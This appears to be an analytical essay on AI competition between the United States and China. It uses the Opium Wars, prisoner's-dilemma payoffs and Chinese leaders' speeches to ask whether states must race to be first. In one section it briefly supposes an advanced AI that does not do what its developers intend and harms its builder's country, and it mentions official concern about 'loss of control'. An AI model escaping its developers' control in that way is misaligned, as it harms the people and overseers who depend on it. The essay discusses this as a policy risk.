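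Dafoe's own example, Japan, suggests that a state can recover after falling behind. Japan was far behind when Perry arrived, but it defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and by 1911 it had freed itself from the last restrictions of its unequal treaties. The Qing did much worse despite starting their arms programme earlier, so a late start was probably not their main problem.

AI may leave states less time to respond than steam did. Huang noted that the changes of the first Industrial Revolution took 100 to 150 years and thinks those from AI will probably come faster. Dafoe gave one technical reason in 2018. At that time, training a system took between one million and 100 million times as much computing power as running it. A developer who had just trained the first AGI might therefore be able to run ten million copies on the same machines.

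But imitation is also getting cheaper. In the 2025 interview, Dafoe cited estimates from the research group Epoch AI that imply the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years, so a model that cost $100 million would cost $10 million two years later. The leaders improve in the meantime, and Dafoe considers a two-year-old model much worse than the best. In mid-2024 Huang put Chinese language models about a year and a half to two years behind American ones. The best open Chinese models are now only months behind the strongest public models, so starting behind has not yet made it impossible to follow.

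### Keeping up and being first

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a state should adopt AI early, not that it has to be first. Japan defeated the Chinese navy in 1894 mostly with ships from British and French yards. China invented gunpowder but lost the Opium Wars to countries that had made better use of it.

Ding also makes a larger historical argument for the same point. In a 2019 talk published with his interview, he discussed the late nineteenth century, when the United States and Germany overtook Britain as industrial powers. He argued that the new industries historians often credit for this, such as electricity, chemicals and steel, took so long to spread that they probably did little for productivity before 1914.

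He gives more credit to what contemporaries called the American system of manufacture. American factories used machine tools, such as turret lathes and milling machines, to cut metal so precisely that parts were interchangeable. They made small arms this way, and later sewing machines, bicycles and cars. If Ding is right, the United States gained on Britain more through diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, than through invention. He also doubts that a country's research spending reliably makes its own economy grow, since other countries can use the results.

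A government that accepted this argument would worry less about which country trains the best model and more about whether its own factories, hospitals and supply depots use good models well. Ding suggests the "industrial internet" as a possible modern equivalent of machine tools. It connects factory machines and collects data from them, which helps firms predict when the machines need maintenance.

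Ding states this argument in the talk without measuring it, but he develops it in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which also covers Britain's Industrial Revolution and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. That is still only three cases, and AI may differ from all of them because it could design better AI, whereas a lathe can only help make a better lathe. If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Dafoe described a commercial version of this in 2018, in which a company with more users gets more data, which improves its product and attracts more users.

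Being first matters a great deal if a lead in AI builds on itself, and much less if most of the benefit comes from slow adoption across the economy. The Opium Wars cannot show which is the case, because no technology of the time could improve itself.

Much of the competition to be first also has little to do with national survival. Huang told 80,000 Hours that an average engineer at Google DeepMind probably wakes up thinking about Anthropic and OpenAI rather than the Chinese company Baidu.

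### When the technology can harm its builder

The steamship *Nemesis* endangered her crew when her iron hull cracked in a storm off southern Africa on the way to China, but she served her owner and posed no danger to Britain. An advanced AI that does not do what its developers intend, however, could harm the country that built it along with everyone else.

A race makes the use of unsafe AI more likely. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe discussed the idea that developers could make AI safe by testing each system thoroughly before using it, as drug companies test a new medicine. In a race, they may not have time. Huang gives the example of a weapon that reacts in a tenth of a second, where a human would need minutes, but sometimes kills its own users. If one army deploys it, the other may feel forced to do the same, although both would prefer that neither had it.

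Huang and Dafoe both compare problems of this kind to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In a version with illustrative payoffs, two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help unless something enforces it, because each state would gain by breaking it.

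Now suppose every state that races causes an expected harm *h* to both sides, because its AI might go wrong. If the rival holds back, racing gives 4 − *h* and holding back gives 3. If the rival races, racing gives 1 − 2*h* and holding back gives −*h*. In both cases, holding back is better when *h* is more than 1. The rival's decision to race is then no reason to join in, because the harm a second racer adds outweighs what it gains. But if *h* is just below 1, both states still race, even though each ends up with less than zero.

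This result depends on the harms from the two states' systems adding together, but a second dangerous system might do little further damage. In that case, if both states race, each gets 1 − *h*, which is always better than the −*h* it would get by holding back while the other raced. If *h* is above 1, each state wants to do whatever the other does.

| Payoffs to the two states | No harm | Each racer causes harm of 2 | Only the first system causes harm of 2 |
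|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One races alone | 4, 0 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | −1, −1 |
| Best choice | Race | Hold back | Do what the rival does |

Governments also act on the harm they expect. A government that wrongly thinks advanced AI is safe will behave as if there were no harm, and its rival will suffer for the mistake too.

### Ways out of a race

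Huang described three ways to avoid a race, one of which is to get so far ahead that the rival cannot compete. He thought American export controls on advanced chips had partly achieved this, and had let the United States regulate AI without constantly worrying about being overtaken. But this leaves the rival in much the position that the Opium Wars argument warns about. China has put more than $100 billion into its semiconductor industry and has good reason to continue.

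Another way is to coordinate. Two governments can link AI to other issues, so that a state that breaks an agreement on AI loses something elsewhere. They can also look for ways to check whether the other side is training systems above an agreed limit. As a precedent, Huang cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Reliable checking may be enough to keep both states from racing if each wants to do what its rival does, but in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma an agreement also needs penalties.

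The last way is to make losing less bad. The leading country could commit in advance to sharing the benefits of AI. Suppose a state that held back while its rival raced got 2 instead of 0, with no harm from AI. It would do better to stay out than to join the race and get 1, although its rival would still gain by racing alone. This proposal addresses the memory of the Opium Wars most directly, because the 0 stands for what happened to the Qing. But the promise would be hard to believe. Huang himself said the first Industrial Revolution went "quite terribly", and mentioned colonialism and the exploitation of workers.

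Governments can also make a race more likely by talking about one. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that even a government that does not consider AI strategically important has to worry if it thinks a rival does, because the rival may take risks to get ahead. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin apparently said it off the cuff while congratulating Russian students on their science projects at a televised event. He also said that Russia would share its AI with the world, but that received much less news coverage.

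National plans have had a similar effect. Ding told Wiblin and Harris that when China published an AI plan in July 2017, many Western observers concluded that their countries had to catch up. Chinese writers at the time thought China was behind, because the Obama administration had published three papers on AI in 2016 and Japan already had plans for robotics. Some people also benefit from the fear of falling behind. Ding mentioned leaked notes for testimony by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, which included competition with China as an argument against breaking up the company.

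## How the memory is used in Chinese debate about AI

In China, the fear of falling behind is linked to the story of the Qing's technological decline. Xi Jinping has used that story to explain his science policy, but he has mostly left it out of his published remarks on AI.

### What Xi has said

Xi (2014), in *在中国科学院第十七次院士大会、中国工程院第十二次院士大会上的讲话*, told the members of China's national academies of science and engineering that backward technology was one of the roots of the country's defeats. He began by noting that 2014 had the same name in the traditional sixty-year calendar cycle as 1894, when China and Japan went to war. He said that from the Ming dynasty onwards, arrogant rulers had closed the country and missed repeated opportunities. He also argued that size alone does not make a country strong, since countries with much smaller economies, populations and territories repeatedly defeated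 China after the Opium War.

Xi then said he had long wondered why Chinese science began to fall behind in the late Ming and early Qing, which is close to the Needham question. He answered with a story about the Kangxi Emperor, who reigned from 1661 to 1722. Western missionaries taught Kangxi astronomy, mathematics, anatomy and philosophy, at one point for two years and five months without a break. In 1708 the court had missionaries start mapping the empire, and ten years later it had an atlas more accurate than any before it. But the court kept the atlas secret, while the missionaries took their data home and published it. For a long time, Westerners knew China's geography better than the Chinese did. Xi concluded that knowledge that is not used is only a refined hobby.

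He made the same complaint about China in 2014, comparing its research system to a relay team in which nobody is waiting to take the baton from the first runner. The atlas example works better as an argument for diffusion than as an explanation of the Opium Wars, since publishing the atlas would not have given the Qing steamships or a better tax system.

Xi also argued for speed and self-reliance in the speech. He compared technological competition to short-track speed skating, in which everyone is accelerating. He said China had to hold core technologies itself and could not be a "technological vassal" of other countries, though this did not mean working behind closed doors. He mentioned AI only in passing, while discussing robots. He said China would be the largest market for robots, but he was not sure that its manufacturers could meet the competition.

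The Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. At these sessions an expert lectures and Xi gives a speech, and lower officials learn what the leadership wants from the published summary. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) and CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) provide the two summaries in English. In 2018 Xi called AI a strategic technology in "a new round" of scientific and industrial change and said that China must have its core technologies firmly in its own hands. In 2025 he named high-end chips and basic software as those technologies and told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

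Neither summary mentions the Qing, but a "new round" implies earlier rounds, and anyone who went to school in China knows that Qing China missed them. Xi may also have said more than the state news agency reported.

Xi was more explicit in public about earlier rounds of technological change. His keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), described the steam engine, electricity and the internet as gains for humanity and did not mention the use of steamships against China. The closest he came was a call to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI", in a passage about helping developing countries. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) links this phrase to the century of humiliation. That is plausible, but the phrase could also apply to any former colony, and Xi was addressing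 many of them.

| Xi's remarks | Qing or Opium War | Earlier technological revolutions | Self-reliance | Risks of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academicians, June 2014 | Yes, at length | Several since the sixteenth century | Yes | No |
| Politburo, October 2018 (summary) | No | Only "a new round" | Yes | Yes |
| Politburo, April 2025 (summary) | No | Only "a new round" | Yes | Yes |
| Academicians, 8 July 2026 | No | Only "a new round" | Yes | Yes |
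| World AI Conference, 17 July 2026 | No, but "historical injustice" | Steam, electricity, the internet | No | Yes |

The two speeches to the academicians make the best comparison, because much of the audience was the same. In the later speech, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed in full, Xi still complained that too little research reached industry and still wanted scientists to work on applications and self-reliance, but he no longer mentioned the Kangxi Emperor or the Opium War. After twelve years as policy, these aims apparently no longer needed to be justified with history.

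Xi had also become more worried about AI itself. He told the academicians that it was increasingly clear that AI was a double-edged sword. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes his tone as shifting from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". In the keynote he called for constant work to "forestall loss of control".

Chinese policy documents have long said that AI must be "controllable", a word that covers both self-reliance and caution. According to Sheehan, in the 2010s it meant roughly that the Chinese state should control the technology it depended on, and from the early 2020s officials also used it to mean keeping AI under human control. Foreign readers who see the word in a speech can easily mistake one meaning for the other.

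### Two arguments for applying AI

Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, uses the Needham question to argue for a modest goal. His September 2025 essay appears in English in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. He agrees with Wu Guosheng that Chinese tradition valued knowledge mainly for its uses, and infers that China will remain weaker than the United States at original breakthroughs, or going "from 0 to 1". He thinks China is much better at going "from 1 to 10", or improving a technology, making it cheaply and selling it widely, as it did with high-speed rail and electric cars.

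Huang Ping therefore thinks China should aim for "not losing", which would already be a kind of victory, instead of trying to win. For that, it needs to keep pace in the most urgent technologies but doesn't have to match the United States in all of them. He wants the government to avoid overspending on basic research, because applied projects often use that label to get the money and then produce only papers. Instead, it should get hospitals, schools and state-owned companies to buy Chinese AI. He also warns against "technological nationalism" and pursuing complete independence, because Chinese firms need foreign partners and markets.

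He recalls that Britain used the steam engine to dominate the world, and he suspects the United States of wanting to make AI a new "colonial" tool by controlling chips and models. He shares the fear that the Opium Wars argument describes, but concludes that China should keep up, not that it should be first.

His reasoning has two weak points. He says China can build on discoveries made elsewhere because other countries cannot seal off basic knowledge. That was largely true of AI when the leading companies published their methods, but they now keep many of those methods, and their strongest models, to themselves. Also, in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a language model could learn to reason by trial and error, without worked examples from people. This looks a good deal like going from 0 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with his cultural argument.

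*China's AI Strategy*, an essay from the same month by Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, also favours applications but doesn't mention the Qing. Di compares American developers to Daoists seeking immortality, because they expect a general model to become godlike in a moment of enlightenment. He likens Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who learns one trade at a time, in mines, ports and hospitals.

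Di's historical examples are the dot-com crash, which he expects American AI companies to repeat, and Mao's civil war strategy of winning the countryside before the cities. In his analogy the countryside is the developing world, where he wants Beijing to use subsidies, cheap finance and diplomatic pressure to get Chinese AI adopted, "even at a loss if necessary". This policy is much more aggressive than Huang Ping's, so a Chinese writer can argue for hard competition without the humiliation story.

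### Dependence on American chips

Selina Xu, a technology analyst, gives the story far more weight in *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* (The Ideas Letter, 2026). She begins at the campus of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, 19 miles from the beach at Humen where Lin Zexu destroyed the opium. In her account, ordinary Chinese people remember that their country industrialised slowly and that foreigners plundered it. They conclude that if China doesn't master technology, others will use it against China.

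In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said that by selling chips to China the United States could make the country's developers "addicted" to American technology. Xu saw a parallel with the Opium Wars. Lutnick was defending the sale of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls, and he probably did not have opium in mind. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese regulators had begun to discourage purchases of the H20 partly because senior officials found his remarks insulting.

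The comparison with opium is loose. Britain fought to keep selling a drug that the Qing wanted to keep out, while the United States mostly refuses to sell China its best chips. Both cases involve dependence on a foreign supplier that can use that dependence for political ends.

Xu also cites a Stanford study in which 84 per cent of respondents in China said that AI excited them, against 38 per cent in the United States. This is good evidence of public enthusiasm in China, but it does not show the cause. Ipsos polls have found similar optimism in Indonesia and Thailand, so recent economic growth may explain as much of the enthusiasm as the nineteenth century does. Xu herself mentions several present-day reasons for China to want AI, including falling property prices, weak consumer spending and an ageing population.

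The American podcaster Nathan Labenz came to a similar view of Chinese motives after two weeks in the country. In *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a September 2026 episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he tries to explain how Beijing sees the United States. He says the main lesson of the century of humiliation is that China "cannot afford to fall behind the frontier of technology", and that its leaders have extended this lesson to not depending on others for key technologies. He thinks the American chip ban is "hitting a nerve" for that reason.

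Labenz gives another example of how Americans remind China of the past. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies form a coalition, gain a decisive lead in AI and then offer their rivals a place in the coalition on its terms. Labenz imagines Chinese readers thinking "they're trying to do it again". Anthropic sponsors the podcast.

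That line is Labenz's own, and he does not attribute it to anyone he met. He promised his contacts anonymity, so nobody can check how many of them talked about the Qing. He reports that several people raised a grievance from the past twenty years, that American complaints about Huawei were hypocritical given how much the United States spied on its own allies.

Labenz says the humiliation is still in living memory because people of 70 remember the Cultural Revolution, which ended in 1976. But those people were born after the century of humiliation ended, by either of its usual end dates. The middle-aged technology entrepreneurs whom Xu met also talked about famine, eating meat once a year and the chaos of the Cultural Revolution. They were afraid that AI could bring back poverty and disorder if China adopted it too slowly or too fast. These memories of Mao's China are as good a reason for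 caution as for speed, but the party prefers an older story in which foreigners did the damage.

### Does the memory explain policy?

The memory might cause Chinese AI policy. If so, the government would be willing to make real sacrifices to avoid depending on foreigners, and would react strongly to reminders like Lutnick's. Alternatively, leaders might use the memory to justify a policy they chose for other reasons. They would then bring it up only when they needed to persuade people, and different people would attach it to different policies. Or foreigners might overuse the memory as an explanation. In that case, it would appear more often in writing for Western readers than in Chinese documents about AI, and countries without such a memory would behave in much the same way as China.

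Chip policy is the strongest evidence that the memory influences what China does. Xi was calling for self-reliance in core technologies by 2014, five years before the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist, so export controls did not create that goal. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, interpreted the April 2025 study session as more bad news for Nvidia. When Washington later eased its ban on a better Nvidia chip, the H200, Chinese officials shunned it, according to Tom's Hardware. If the Chinese government had only wanted the best AI as soon as possible, it would have bought all the H200s it could get.

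But ordinary strategy also explains the refusal. Orders that go to Nvidia do not go to Huawei, and Washington could stop the supply again, as it had before. The past few years alone would give a Chinese official reason to worry about that. The United States has its own chip programme, for which Congress voted about $52 billion in 2022, though no foreign fleet ever forced it to sign an unequal treaty. The memory probably makes Chinese leaders quicker to see dependence as a danger and more willing to make sacrifices to end it, though nobody can say by how much.

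The memory does much less to explain the stress on applications. Xi drew the lesson that applications matter from the Kangxi Emperor, and Huang Ping drew it from the Needham question, but Di drew it from neither. Someone who remembers the *Nemesis* could just as easily conclude that China must build the most powerful AI first. Chinese firms would also find it hard to copy the American approach because they lack the chips. Di writes that weakness in computing power pushed Chinese developers to look for better algorithms. Labenz cites the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose developer had to suspend new paid subscriptions, as a case where the shortage clearly mattered. It is therefore hard to tell how far Chinese firms focus on applications by choice.

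China's regulation of AI is evidence against any simple claim that the memory of the Opium Wars drives the country to race. Chinese developers have to submit models to regulators for assessment before releasing them to the public, and they have to label AI-generated content. Xu cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, which found that China issued as many national AI requirements in the first half of 2025 as in the previous three years. A government that thought any delay would lead to another Opium War would not impose these rules. The party also wants to control information and prevent unrest over lost jobs, and it evidently thinks those aims are worth some delay. The rules slow development less than they appear to, though, because the main ones for generative AI cover services to the public and not internal research.

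The pattern of who brings up the memory gives some support to the idea that foreigners overuse it. In these examples, it is most prominent in Xu's English-language essay and Labenz's American podcast, and mostly absent from Xi's statements on AI. Labenz also noticed that nobody he met in China described AI as a race. But officials seldom need to mention history that every schoolchild learns. Sheehan points out that people throughout the Chinese system quote Xi's words to win regulatory fights and grants, so they have less reason to bring up the Qing when Xi leaves it out of a speech.

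The AI talks that the United States and China planned for autumn 2026 fit all three possibilities. Xi was due in Washington on 24 September, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side of the AI talks. A Chinese government that feared loss of control would want such talks, and so would one that mainly hoped to get the chip controls lifted. Labenz proposed that the United States trade chips, and perhaps some chip-making knowledge, for Chinese expertise in batteries, solar power and robotics, so that each country would depend on the other. If an agreement only limited what China could build, Chinese leaders could easily compare it to an unequal treaty. In his July keynote, Xi objected to "placing one country's security over that of others" and, a few sentences later, called for common rules on AI.
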